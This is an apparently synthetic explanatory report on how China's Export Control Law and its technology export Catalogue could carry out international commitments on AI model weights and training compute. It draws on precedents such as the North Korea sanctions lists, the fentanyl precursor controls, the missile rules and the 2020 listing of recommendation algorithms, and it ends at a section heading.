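# Using China's export control law to carry out international commitments on AI

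## China's two export-control systems and what an AI agreement might ask of them

An export control is a rule that bars certain goods, software or know-how from leaving a country, or lets them leave only under a government licence. Most countries apply such rules to weapons and to the materials and machines used to make them. China has two export-control systems, and since 2020 one of them has covered some artificial intelligence (AI) technology.

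If China promised other states that it would keep certain AI models from going abroad, or limit the computing power used to build them, could it use its export-control law to keep that promise? No binding multilateral agreement of this kind is in force. But *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*, an article in the Pakistani daily The News, reported that China and the United States launched a consultation framework and a crisis line for advanced AI in September 2026. Anyone drafting a firmer promise, or checking that China was keeping it, would first need to know what each of China's two export-control systems covers and who runs it.

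| | Export Control Law system | Catalogue system |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Export Control Law (2020) | Foreign Trade Law (latest revision 2025) |
| Detailed rules | Dual-Use Regulation (2024) | Regulations on technology import and export (2001, latest revision 2020) |
| List | The dual-use list | The Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export |
| Who runs it | Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), under a national coordinating body | MOFCOM with the Ministry of Science and Technology |
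| What it covers | Goods, technologies and services | Technologies |
| Stopgap for unlisted items | Temporary control for up to two years, with at most two extensions | Temporary ban or restriction with the State Council's approval; the statute sets no time limit |

### The Export Control Law and the dual-use list

The newer system begins with the National People's Congress's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). Under Article 1, its two main purposes are to protect national security and interests and to perform "nonproliferation and other international obligations". The law covers dual-use items, which are goods, technologies and services with civilian uses that also have military uses or add to military potential. It also covers military products, nuclear items, and anything else whose control serves those two purposes. Technical data about a controlled item counts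 as part of the item, which matters for AI because a trained model is a file rather than a physical product.

Exporters need a licence for every item on the control list. MOFCOM can also place an unlisted item under temporary control. For any other item, an exporter must still apply for a licence if it knows or should know that the export may endanger national security, help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or be used for terrorism.

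In 2024 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a regulation setting out the procedure for dual-use items. *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026), an English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), shows that MOFCOM does the daily work. Major policies need approval from the State Council, or from the State Council together with the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The foreign affairs department joins MOFCOM in rating the risk of destination countries, and one factor in that rating is the need to fulfil treaties that China has joined.

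Article 47 of the Dual-Use Regulation applies the dual-use licensing procedure to the Export Control Law's residual category of "other" goods, technologies and services. An AI model with no obvious military use could therefore go through MOFCOM's licensing if Beijing decided that controlling it served national security or an international obligation.

The system already covers some software. On 30 November 2026 MOFCOM announced controls on legged robots, which the Taiwanese news site UDN covered in *機器人也列出口管制！陸納管足式、輪足機器人及關鍵技術* (2026). From 29 December exporters will need licences for robots above certain performance levels and for software designed for legged robots, including systems that collect data and train models for them. MOFCOM cited national security and non-proliferation obligations. Describing a general-purpose language model in a control list would be a different task, because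 the model isn't tied to a particular machine.

### The Foreign Trade Law and the Catalogue

The older system grew out of trade law. Wei (2025), in *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)*, presents the successive Chinese texts of the Foreign Trade Law side by side. In the version now in force, Article 16 leaves trade in goods and technology free unless another law or regulation provides otherwise. Article 18 lists the grounds on which the state may ban or restrict that trade. National security comes first, and the others include public health, short domestic supply and the terms of a treaty that China has joined. Article 20 makes MOFCOM responsible for drawing up, with other departments, the lists of banned and restricted goods and technologies. The Catalogue is the list for technology exports.

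The State Council's *Administrative Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Technology Import and Export* (2020) define a technology export as a transfer of technology from inside China to outside it through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. This includes selling or licensing a patent, handing over a trade secret, and providing a technical service. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), describes the three tiers of control. Exporters may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence for restricted ones, and may export all others freely but must register the contract.

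The Catalogue is long and miscellaneous. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates the July 2025 edition, in which each entry has a code, a technology name and "control points" that fix its scope. A code ending in J marks a prohibited technology and one ending in X a restricted technology, after the Chinese words for each. The prohibited technologies include rare-earth refining, the encryption of China's BeiDou navigation satellites, and the making of Xuan paper for calligraphy. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), interprets recent additions as a record of the technologies in which China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries. If that reading is right, a foreign government could not tell from the Catalogue alone whether China listed a technology to honour a promise or to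 strengthen its bargaining position.

### Where the two systems meet

Both systems can apply to technology, so the law needs a rule for the overlap. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes an English text of the 2001 regulations on technology import and export. Article 45 of that text sends nuclear technology, military technology and "any other technology under export control" to the laws and regulations made for them. On that rule, a technology on the dual-use list follows the dual-use procedure and not the Catalogue's. (The State Council has revised the regulations three times since, so the article number may have changed.)

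The two systems are legally separate, although MOFCOM oversees both. The law firm Akin notes in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that neither the Foreign Trade Law nor the technology regulations form part of China's dual-use regime. MOFCOM used both systems in the same week in October 2026, when it proposed new Catalogue entries under trade law and imposed new or revised dual-use controls on items related to drones, tunnel boring machines and dredgers.

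For AI, the difference between goods and technology matters most in practice. Model files and source code are technology and could go in either the Catalogue or the dual-use list. Computer chips are goods, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) explains that the Catalogue does not customarily include equipment; a separate catalogue covers goods that need an export permit. Chip-design know-how therefore fits in the Catalogue, while finished chips fit more naturally on the dual-use list or in the goods catalogue. The exclusion of equipment is only a custom, though, and the October 2026 draft departs from it by extending some solar entries to production equipment.

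### How the systems developed

The Catalogue is almost two decades older than the Export Control Law, and AI entered it a few weeks before that law existed.

- **2001.** The government draws up the Catalogue, and the State Council issues the regulations on technology import and export.
- **2008.** MOFCOM and the science ministry revise the Catalogue. The law firm Fieldfisher describes it as a stable list, with this revision and the one in 2020 as the only changes in its first two decades.
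- **28 August 2020.** A further revision adds restrictions on AI and network-security technologies, as China Justice Observer records in its *China Laws Portal*.
- **17 October 2020.** The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopts the Export Control Law, which takes effect on 1 December.
- **December 2023.** MOFCOM and the science ministry publish a new full edition of the Catalogue.
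- **30 September 2024.** The State Council issues the Dual-Use Regulation, in force from 1 December. It replaces four older sets of rules, on nuclear dual-use products, missiles, biological products and chemicals. MOFCOM publishes the dual-use list on 15 November.
- **July 2025.** The two ministries add battery and lithium-extraction technologies to the Catalogue and remove traditional Chinese building technology.
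- **27 December 2025.** The legislature adopts the revised Foreign Trade Law, in force from 1 March 2026.
- **16 October 2026.** The two ministries issue Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions to the Catalogue, 23 of them AI technologies, and requires exporters to register such exports at once.

MOFCOM's Announcement 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), set 15 November as the deadline for comments. Lawyers were still describing the additions as proposals in early December, so exporters must now comply with the registration duty but not with the new bans and licence requirements.

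The four rules that the 2024 regulation replaced all dealt with weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them. The Export Control Law system thus has its roots in non-proliferation, where countries commonly turn shared commitments into national licensing. The Catalogue has its roots in trade and industrial policy and has less history of serving international agreements, but Beijing used it for its AI proposals. MOFCOM's spokesperson said the proposals were meant to prevent misuse, keep AI under human control and advance its international governance (*商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, a question-and-answer text carried by Xinhua, 2026). An AI agreement would have similar aims.

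### The AI terms that an agreement would use

A modern AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model does its task well. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without its developer's help or permission. Most customers never receive the weights and instead send questions over the internet to a model running on the developer's computers.

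An open-weight release puts a model's weights online for anyone to download. Most of China's leading AI companies release models this way, and ChinaTalk credits the practice with winning them trust and users around the world. An open-weight release is narrower than an open-source one because the training data and training code usually stay private. A company can stop offering the weights, but it cannot recall the copies that people already have.

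Training computation is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Regulators can use it as a rough proxy for how capable a model will be, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common regulatory threshold is 10^26 FLOP. ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, put the largest training runs behind released Chinese models at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP as of October 2026, a fifth of that threshold.

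Accelerator chips carry out huge numbers of these calculations in parallel. Developers link thousands of chips into clusters to train large models. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations. Unlike weights, chips are physical objects that pass through customs.

### Two model clauses

Two kinds of international commitment on AI matter most for export control. A transfer commitment is a promise not to pass certain AI models, technology or hardware abroad, or to do so only on agreed conditions. A compute commitment is a promise to limit, report or license large amounts of AI computing power or large training runs. The two clauses below are invented, and no government has proposed them. They use specific numbers and verbs so that Chinese law can be tested against exact wording.

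The transfer clause:

> Each Party shall ensure that no person in its territory transfers the weights of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more floating-point operations to a recipient outside that territory, whether by delivery, by remote access to the weights or by publication, unless the Party has licensed the transfer in advance. Each licence shall forbid the recipient to pass the weights on without the Party's consent.

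The compute clause:

> No person may begin a training run of 10^26 or more floating-point operations in a Party's territory, or supply 10,000 or more accelerator chips from that territory to one end user abroad, without a licence from that Party. Each Party shall report every such licence to the other Parties within 30 days.

The 10^26 figure matches one of the thresholds in the October 2026 draft, so the comparison does not require a debate about which number to use. By the estimates above, no Chinese model released by that October would have reached that threshold.

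The transfer clause lets a developer answer foreign customers' questions over the internet, because the weights stay where they are. But it in effect ends open-weight release above the threshold, because a licence would have to bind every person who downloads the file, and no developer can arrange that. The word "territory" is also a problem. CSET's translators note that the Dual-Use Regulation treats only mainland China as the inside, so a transfer from Shenzhen to Hong Kong is an export, but a transfer from Hong Kong to a foreign country is not. A treaty partner would probably assume that China's promise covered both.

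The compute clause covers both chip exports and training runs, which Chinese law treats very differently. Shipping chips abroad is an ordinary export of goods. A training run in a data centre in Inner Mongolia sends nothing across a border and transfers nothing to a foreigner, so it is not an export under either system. Chinese law also has no ready counterpart to the duty to report licences to other governments, because Chinese exporters report to MOFCOM.

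## How an international promise becomes a Chinese export control

If China accepted the transfer clause, a developer in Hangzhou would still follow the lists and announcements that MOFCOM publishes. The promise would affect the developer's exports only after officials wrote it into one of those documents. Chinese law gives officials several ways to do this. Almost all are optional, and they differ in the kind of promise that can justify using them.

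### Which provisions mention international promises

The key phrase is 履行防扩散等国际义务, roughly "to perform non-proliferation and other international obligations". It appears in the National People's Congress's *PRC Export Control Law* (2020, bilingual text translated by the law firm Covington & Burling), in the purpose clause, the definition of controlled items, and the articles on temporary control and bans. The State Council repeated it throughout the Dual-Use Regulation, which CSET translates as "international obligations such as nonproliferation". Two provisions use different words, and the Foreign Trade Law, the statute on which the Catalogue is based, has its own wording.

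| Provision | What officials can do under it | Promise that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Law, Articles 1 and 2 | Control exports; bring "other" goods, technologies and services within the law | International obligations |
| Export Control Law, Article 9 | Put unlisted items under temporary control | International obligations |
| Export Control Law, Article 10 | Ban exports of a controlled item, everywhere or to named countries and recipients | International obligations |
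| Export Control Law, Article 13(2) | Weigh a licence application | International obligations and commitments |
| Dual-Use Regulation, Article 10 | Rate the risk of a destination | International obligations; treaties and agreements; binding Security Council resolutions; other factors |
| Dual-Use Regulation, Articles 12 and 13 | Impose temporary controls and bans | International obligations |
| Dual-Use Regulation, Article 47 | Apply the regulation to items that are not dual-use | International obligations |
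| Foreign Trade Law, Article 18(11) | Ban or restrict trade in goods or technology | Treaties and agreements that China has joined |

Under the first paragraph of Article 9 of the Export Control Law, MOFCOM and other departments draw up the control lists in line with the law and export-control policy, without having to cite a particular international obligation. But officials must base temporary controls and bans on a need to protect national security and interests or to perform international obligations.

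The "or" between security and international obligations is partly an interpretation, because the Chinese text separates the two purposes with only an enumeration comma (、), which Covington's translators render as "and". It therefore isn't certain that an international obligation alone would justify a temporary control. This uncertainty matters little in practice, since MOFCOM can cite both purposes, as it does in recent announcements.

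The Foreign Trade Law is looser than the Export Control Law. Article 18 lists twelve grounds for restricting trade in goods and technology, and the last covers any other need to restrict it. Under Article 19, the state may also take any necessary measure on such trade to maintain international peace and security. Restrictions that carry out a promise about dangerous AI models would fit several of these grounds.

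### Whether a political commitment is enough

An understanding on AI might well be a joint statement that is not legally binding. The Export Control Law seems to treat such a statement differently from a treaty. The law usually refers to 义务 (obligations), but Article 13(2), on licence decisions, adds 对外承诺 (commitments made to the outside world). Because that article lists both, "obligations" alone probably has a narrower meaning, most likely duties that are binding under international law.

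Article 10 of the Dual-Use Regulation makes the meaning of "international obligations" a little less clear. It lists them separately from treaties and agreements, and also from binding Security Council resolutions. If "obligations" meant binding duties, the word would already cover treaties and resolutions, though the drafters may have listed them separately just to be thorough. Neither the regulation nor the Export Control Law defines the word.

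On the narrow reading, a political commitment matters only for items that already need a licence. MOFCOM could cite it when refusing an application, but could not rely on it alone to bring a new item under temporary control. Article 18 of the regulation similarly sets a lower bar for pausing a licence than for withdrawing or changing it. Suppose MOFCOM licensed a transfer of model weights to a foreign company in March, and China joined a non-binding declaration against such transfers in June. If the declaration significantly changed one of the factors behind the licence, MOFCOM would have to tell the exporter to stop using the licence. MOFCOM could withdraw the licence or make the exporter apply to change it only if it found that the change in that factor might pose a significant risk to national security and interests or to the performance of international obligations. Otherwise, the exporter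 could resume using it.

The narrow reading would rarely stop a government that wanted to act. Officials can always invoke "national security and interests", and a state that has just signed a declaration about dangerous models can easily describe their uncontrolled export as a threat to its interests. Exporters would also struggle to challenge that claim. Under Article 41 of the Export Control Law, a company that MOFCOM refuses a licence can ask for administrative reconsideration, but the result is final. The Foreign Trade Law lets a company sue, but the company would then have to overcome that law's open-ended twelfth ground.

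These articles let Beijing act on a political commitment if officials justify the measure on national security grounds. They don't compel it to act on either a political commitment or a treaty, because the powers to impose temporary controls and bans are discretionary. A treaty would give officials a clearer legal basis and allow the other parties to complain of a breach. For a foreign government, the announcement that MOFCOM issues afterwards is better evidence that China has carried out a promise than the promise's legal form.

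### Items with no military use

Article 47 of the Dual-Use Regulation extends the regulation to the Export Control Law's residual category of other items, so the regulation's licences and end-user certificates are available even for an item that nobody calls dual-use. Negotiators therefore do not need to settle whether a general-purpose language model "adds to military potential". They could argue over that for a long time, because a model may help with military work, but so may ordinary software such as a spreadsheet.

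Article 13 of the regulation, on export bans, mentions only "specific dual-use items". To ban exports of an item that falls only in the residual category, MOFCOM would have to either read Article 13 together with Article 47 or rely on Article 10 of the Export Control Law, which covers all kinds of controlled items. Temporary controls don't have this problem, because Article 12 of the regulation applies to any goods, technologies and services outside the dual-use list.

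Chinese officials already license exports for reasons unrelated to weapons. *中国によるフェンタニル関連品目の輸出規制の強化等について*, by the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC (2026), notes that China's annual licensing catalogue for dual-use items and technologies includes certain chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Exporters apply for licences under the Export Control Law and the Dual-Use Regulation to ship them to particular countries. The officials who wrote the chemicals list evidently knew that most of these substances weren't dual-use in the military sense, since they added a note to the magnesium entry placing any magnesium that does count as dual-use under export control.

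### The instruments compared

Once officials have grounds to act, they must choose an instrument. The Catalogue and the Export Control Law system together provide seven, if the Foreign Trade Law's stopgap measure is counted separately.

| Instrument | Who approves | Speed | Duration | Legal reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use list | MOFCOM with other departments; State Council for major policies | No fixed period; the November 2026 robot controls take effect 29 days after their announcement | No expiry | Listed goods, technologies and services, for all destinations |
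| Temporary control | State Council, alone or with the Central Military Commission | No notice period in the law | Two years, extendable twice, so six at most | Any unlisted goods, technologies and services |
| Ban by item, country or recipient | State Council, alone or with the Central Military Commission | No notice period in the law | No limit | Controlled items, for all destinations or named ones |
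| Restricted-party list | MOFCOM | Immediate in the June 2026 listing | Until MOFCOM removes the party | Dual-use items going to named foreign importers and end users |
| Duty to seek a licence for risky unlisted items | Nobody; the duty follows from the exporter's knowledge or a notice from MOFCOM | Immediate | As long as the risk lasts | Any unlisted item, but only for three kinds of risk |
| The Catalogue | MOFCOM with the science ministry | The 2025 changes applied on publication; the 2026 AI draft was still pending after seven weeks | No expiry | Technologies |
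| Temporary decision outside the Catalogue | State Council | No notice period in the law | No limit stated | Specific goods and technologies |

A temporary control can last at most six years, including extensions, which limits its use for a long-lived agreement. Before each term ends, MOFCOM must review the control and then cancel it, extend it or move the item to the dual-use list. The State Council set the six-year limit by regulation. The Export Control Law caps each term at two years but does not limit the number of extensions, so the State Council could allow more without an amendment to the law.

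A ban is usually a second step, because Article 10 of the Export Control Law applies to items that are already under control. The restricted-party list covers people and organisations, so it would suit a promise not to supply a particular foreign laboratory, but it can't be used to enforce a rule against exporting the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

Article 12 of the Export Control Law requires exporters to seek a licence for unlisted items that may carry any of three risks, but a breach of international obligations is not one of them. A company that sent the weights of a very large model to a harmless foreign university would break the transfer clause without necessarily triggering this duty. MOFCOM can close part of the gap by notifying a company that a planned export may carry one of the three risks. That would be useful in an emergency, but other governments might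 never hear of a notice to a single company.

Adding to the Catalogue can be quick or slow. Announcement 28 of 2025, which made the battery-technology changes, took effect the day it was published. MOFCOM had first consulted departments, industry, academics and the public, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*. The 2026 AI proposals went out for comment instead, and ChinaTalk found no precedent in earlier revisions for making exporters register in the meantime.

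### The transfer clause under temporary control and under the Catalogue

If officials used temporary control to carry out the transfer clause, the work would go roughly as follows.

1. MOFCOM defines the item as the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more floating-point operations. If the weights are not on the dual-use list, Article 12 of the regulation covers them, and MOFCOM need not show a military use.
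2. MOFCOM chooses its ground. It can cite international obligations if the clause is part of a treaty, and would do better to cite national security and interests if the clause is part of a political declaration.
3. The State Council approves the control, alone or with the Central Military Commission.
4. MOFCOM publishes an announcement. From its effective date, exporters need a licence for these weights whatever the destination.
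5. Within two years MOFCOM reviews the control and decides whether to cancel it, extend it or put the weights on the dual-use list.

This instrument fits the clause's ban on passing weights on especially well. Article 24 of the regulation already requires end users to make the commitments that MOFCOM requires and bars them from transferring an item to a third party without MOFCOM's permission, so the ban needs no new drafting. The regulation also counts donations, exhibitions, cooperation and assistance as exports, so giving the weights away would not avoid the licence.

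The Catalogue is easier for officials to use at the start. MOFCOM and the science ministry would add a restricted entry for the same weights, and Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law lets them do so without the State Council's separate approval. They could justify the entry on the treaty ground if there were a treaty, and otherwise on national security or the catch-all ground. The entry would have no expiry date. Announcement 48 already proposes a restricted entry for the core technology of large models, using the same 10^26 figure, so much of the drafting is done.

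The difficulty is controlling a technology after its export is licensed. The Foreign Trade Law imposes no general duty on foreign end users to keep a technology to themselves, so MOFCOM would probably have to prohibit onward transfer in each licence or insist that each contract prohibit it. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reported that MOFCOM's spokesperson promised automatic licences for open-source AI development under the October draft, with exports going ahead once the exporter had registered. The transfer clause requires a licence with a binding condition, which an automatic licence for an open release could not provide. Beijing could keep the entry and drop the automatic licence, but that would reverse a policy it has just announced.

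The interim registration duty already covers exporters who license such weights to foreign users, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal notes that registration is separate from an export licence and mainly informs MOFCOM of what is being exported. For the transfer clause, registration would therefore only provide useful information.

MOFCOM would have difficulty applying both the Catalogue and export controls to the same model weights. Announcement 28 placed dual-use technologies under the export-control system, and under Article 80 of the Foreign Trade Law, other laws and regulations take precedence for dual-use items and for items tied to security or international obligations. Temporary control followed by a place on the dual-use list would match the clause more closely, but Beijing has so far chosen the Catalogue for AI models.

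### Security Council resolutions on North Korea

China has turned international rules into export controls before, most clearly under the United Nations sanctions on North Korea. In 2013, 2016, 2017 and 2018, MOFCOM and other agencies issued lists of dual-use items banned from export there. Each new list added to the earlier ones, as Baker McKenzie explained when the third appeared. MOFCOM took the contents from the UN. In Announcement 22 of 2016, it cited Resolution 2270 and the Security Council document it had used for the list.

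Announcement 9 of 2017 is the most useful of these for AI because much of it concerns software and know-how. The banned exports include software for modelling the aerodynamics of rockets and drones, source code for navigation systems, and technology for developing or producing the listed equipment. MOFCOM and four other agencies issued it on 25 January 2017, eight weeks after the Security Council adopted Resolution 2321, and it took effect immediately. The Export Control Law didn't exist yet, so the agencies relied on the Foreign Trade Law's provisions on the grounds for restricting trade and the power to make lists, which are now in Articles 18 and 20.

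China restricted fuel exports under Security Council Resolution 2375 sooner than dual-use exports. The Council adopted the resolution on 11 September 2017, and eleven days later MOFCOM's *关于执行联合国安理会2375号决议的公告* (2017) banned exports of condensate and liquefied natural gas to North Korea. It also restricted refined petroleum, citing the UN's ceiling for all member states combined of 500,000 barrels for the last three months of 2017 and two million barrels a year from 2018. The dual-use list under the same resolution came only in 2018. Byrne, in *China bans 32 dual use items for export to North Korea*, reported its 32 items and noted that China seemed to be late in carrying out some of the UN measures. The dual-use list probably took longer because fuels have customs codes, whereas dual-use equipment needs technical descriptions. Model weights would also need technical descriptions, so controls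 on them would be slower too.

These cases show that China can copy an international list, including software, into domestic law within weeks. They are less reassuring about how it would carry out an AI agreement. Security Council resolutions of this kind bind every UN member, and China, as a permanent member, could have vetoed them. The lists came ready-made and concerned one small economy with which most trade in sensitive technology was already suspect. An AI clause would apply to customers worldwide and would need definitions that no UN committee has written.

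### Drug precursors and the bargain with Washington

The controls on drug precursors, the chemicals from which traffickers make fentanyl and other drugs, are closer to what an AI agreement might look like, because they came out of a political bargain and concern ordinary commercial goods. For years China had required licences to export certain precursors to a few named neighbours. Orrick's *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024) names these as Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan, and identifies the precursor catalogue and the North Korea lists as China's only measures at the time aimed at specific destinations.

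In 2025 the United States put a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl. In trade talks later that year China agreed to help keep precursors out of the United States, and Washington cut the tariff to 10 per cent, according to CISTEC. On 10 November five Chinese agencies added the United States, Mexico and Canada to the list of countries and required a licence to export 13 named chemicals to them. Xinhua's *China tightens precursor chemical exports, mandates licenses for U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2025) reported that the rule took effect immediately. WorldECR's *China enacts restrictions on precursor chemicals to US following Trump-Xi deal* (2025) connected it to commitments the two presidents had made. Under these rules, exports of the same chemicals to other countries still needed no licence.

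On 22 May 2026 the agencies added three more chemicals to the North American list, bringing it to 16. CISTEC could not tell whether this followed from the meeting of the two presidents a week earlier. China extended its controls even though the American side of the bargain had changed. The US Supreme Court had struck down the fentanyl tariff, and Washington had replaced it with a temporary 10 per cent tariff under another statute. There was also some enforcement, with authorities in Hubei province handling 22 cases involving fentanyl precursors by February 2026. Some of these cases began with information from the US Drug Enforcement Administration.

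The precursor case is a limited precedent for AI. Officials already had a working scheme for precursors and only had to add countries and chemicals to it, which probably explains the speed. The chemicals are also a small part of China's trade, and requiring licences for them costs the industry little. Controlling the weights of China's largest models, by contrast, would affect companies whose business depends on giving weights away. Still, the case shows that a political commitment can lead to a Chinese export control. CISTEC's source for the agreement is a White House fact sheet, and Beijing turned that agreement into a binding licence requirement for its exporters.

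### Missile rules modelled on a regime that China had not joined

China did something similar two decades earlier, but much more slowly. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a group of states that coordinate their missile exports. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* describes it as a set of voluntary guidelines with no legal authority, focused on missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. China was not a member, but in February 1992 it declared that it would observe the guidelines. For the next ten years, officials applied them administratively, without a published control list.

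In November 2000 China went further and promised the United States a comprehensive list of missile-related and dual-use items that would need an export licence. According to the Arms Control Association, China said it would publish the list "at an early date". In September 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the United States imposed sanctions after accusing a Chinese company of transferring missile technology to Pakistan. China issued the list, with regulations, in August 2002, 21 months after the promise and two months before President Jiang Zemin's planned visit to President Bush's ranch in Texas.

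Article 1 of the State Council's *Regulations on Export Control of Missiles and Missile-related Items and Technologies* (2002) lists their purposes as strengthening export control and protecting state security and social and public interests, but does not include meeting international obligations. China therefore used binding rules, based on its own security, to carry out a non-binding promise modelled on a non-binding regime. It could carry out an AI declaration the same way today.

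That month, a Chinese Foreign Ministry official told journalists that the drafters had drawn heavily on the MTCR, added items that it lacked, and left out a small number of its items (Liu 2002, *Briefing by Director General Liu Jieyi on New Export Controls for Missiles*). According to the official, some of the omitted items did not exist in China, and in other cases the experts "do not know exactly what they are". *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2011), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, likewise says that China "borrowed" the regime's guidelines and annex. But China decided what to borrow, and other governments had to compare the two lists to find what China had left out.

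There was disagreement even about what China had promised on missile exports. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US State Department argued at one point that China had accepted the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) but not its annex, which lists the items the guidelines cover. At another point, the department said that China would control exports consistently with both. An AI commitment to restrict "the most advanced models" without an agreed threshold would create similar confusion.

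Liu denied that the rules were timed for an American official's visit to Beijing, saying they came out when they were ready. That may be true, since the list was long and technical. But Orrick's list of older Chinese export rules shows that the regulations on military products, biological items and chemicals all followed between 14 and 18 October 2002, in the eleven days before the Texas meeting was due. The experts may have finished all of them at once, but it seems more likely that the summit pushed officials to finish them. Liu himself mentioned that the United States had made a commitment on satellite launches in exchange in November 2000, much as it cut a tariff in 2025.

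The missile rules stayed in force for 22 years, until the Dual-Use Regulation replaced them in December 2024. Unlike the North Korea lists and the precursor controls, they applied to every destination. When asked which countries the rules covered, Liu replied that they named none, and "no names means all names".

### A phrase that also appears in listings of Japanese firms

A sceptic can object that the language about international obligations means little, because MOFCOM also uses it for measures unrelated to any agreement. The best evidence is two notices about Japanese entities. MOFCOM's *商务部:将20家日本实体列入出口管制管控名单* (2026), issued on 24 February, put 20 of them on the restricted-party list, including shipbuilding and aero-engine companies of the Mitsubishi group. Four months later MOFCOM (2026) added 20 more, including Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. In the same opening to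 both notices, MOFCOM says it is acting to protect national security and interests and to fulfil "international obligations such as nonproliferation". The specific reason it gives in both is that the entities help to strengthen Japan's military, and it cites no treaty, resolution or agreement in either.

The phrase wasn't legally necessary there, because international obligations are not a ground for listing. Article 18 of the Export Control Law allows MOFCOM to list an importer or end user that breaks end-use rules, may endanger national security and interests, or uses controlled items for terrorism. MOFCOM seems to have copied the words from the law's purpose clause as a standard opening, and the objection is right to that extent. If MOFCOM one day controls AI model weights "to fulfil international obligations such as nonproliferation", other governments will not be able to tell from those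 words alone that it is keeping a promise to them.

The notices that did carry out promises support the same conclusion. For North Korea, MOFCOM named the resolution. In the May 2026 notice on fentanyl precursors, the five agencies wrote only that they wanted to manage exports better. They did not use the phrase or mention the agreement with Washington, so a search of MOFCOM's announcements for the phrase would find the Japanese listings but miss the fentanyl controls. MOFCOM's spokesperson also cited no treaty when defending the AI proposals of October 2026.

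The phrase is part of the legal test for temporary controls and bans in Articles 9 and 10 of the Export Control Law, so officials can still use it there even if MOFCOM has often used it loosely elsewhere. A negotiator who wanted more than that could ask MOFCOM to name the agreement in the announcement and state that the listed items come from it, as MOFCOM did for the North Korea lists.

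## The 2020 listing of recommendation algorithms and the TikTok sale

In August 2020 MOFCOM and the science ministry added the technology behind personalised content feeds to the Catalogue. This is China's best-known control on an AI technology, though it did not carry out an international commitment. At the time, the US government was trying to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell the American business of TikTok, its short-video app, which depends on such a feed. The dispute lasted until January 2026 and offers a rare chance to see how a restricted AI entry affects an actual transfer, and how much of the process other governments can observe.

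### What the revision changed

Announcement 38 of 28 August 2020 took effect the day it came out. By Baker McKenzie's count, the two ministries added 23 restricted technologies, rewrote the control points of 21 more and removed nine, of which four had been prohibited and five restricted. Many of the changes had nothing to do with AI. Han Kun's *Brief Analysis of China’s Technology Export Management System*, a commentary by a Beijing law firm, lists cashmere goat breeding and large wind tunnels among the additions, and caffeine production and firewall software among the removals. But according to CISTEC's *中国における EV 用電池正極材料等の製造技術等の輸出規制について* (2025), the revision also added security-related high technology to a Catalogue that had originally covered ordinary items unrelated to security.

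The ministries listed the AI technologies as five new control points under an existing restricted entry, "information processing technology", rather than among the 23 new entries. The rest of that entry deals largely with Chinese-language computing. The new points covered speech synthesis, AI interactive interfaces, speech evaluation, automated exam marking and personalised recommendation.

The wording of the two points that mattered for TikTok has changed once since then. The 2020 text below comes from CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology*, and the 2023 text from CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the December 2023 edition. CSET lists every change the ministries made in July 2025, and none affects this entry.

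| | August 2020 | December 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis" | "Data analysis-based personalized information push service technology", with five component technologies as examples | Unchanged |
| AI interfaces | "Artificial intelligence (AI) interactive interface technology", with speech recognition, microphone arrays, speech waking and interactive understanding as examples | "Specialized artificial intelligence (AI) interactive interface technology for Chinese and for ethnic minority languages" | Unchanged |

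The interface entry became much narrower in 2023. The 2020 wording would have covered a Chinese company's English-language voice assistant, but the 2023 wording probably does not.

The recommendation point became longer but no narrower. Its name probably didn't change, because Han Kun's English version of the 2020 point already has "personalized information push service technology". The ministries added a list of components: learning a user's preferences, sensing them in real time, modelling the features of content, matching the two, and the large-scale computing that supports all this. The list ends with "and so on" and sets no minimum number of users, amount of data or level of accuracy, so on a literal reading it covers an online shop's product suggestions as well as TikTok's feed.

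The ministries sometimes set numerical thresholds. In the same 2023 entry, technology for translating out of Chinese is covered only if it scores above 4.5 out of 5 on a machine-translation scale. In Announcement 28 of 2025, they restricted the technology for making lithium iron phosphate, a battery material, only if the powder reaches a density of 2.58 grams per cubic centimetre under a stated pressure and meets two further performance tests. A battery company can check its product against these figures, but a company with a recommendation system has to ask whether its technology is covered.

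### What "restricted" required of an exporter

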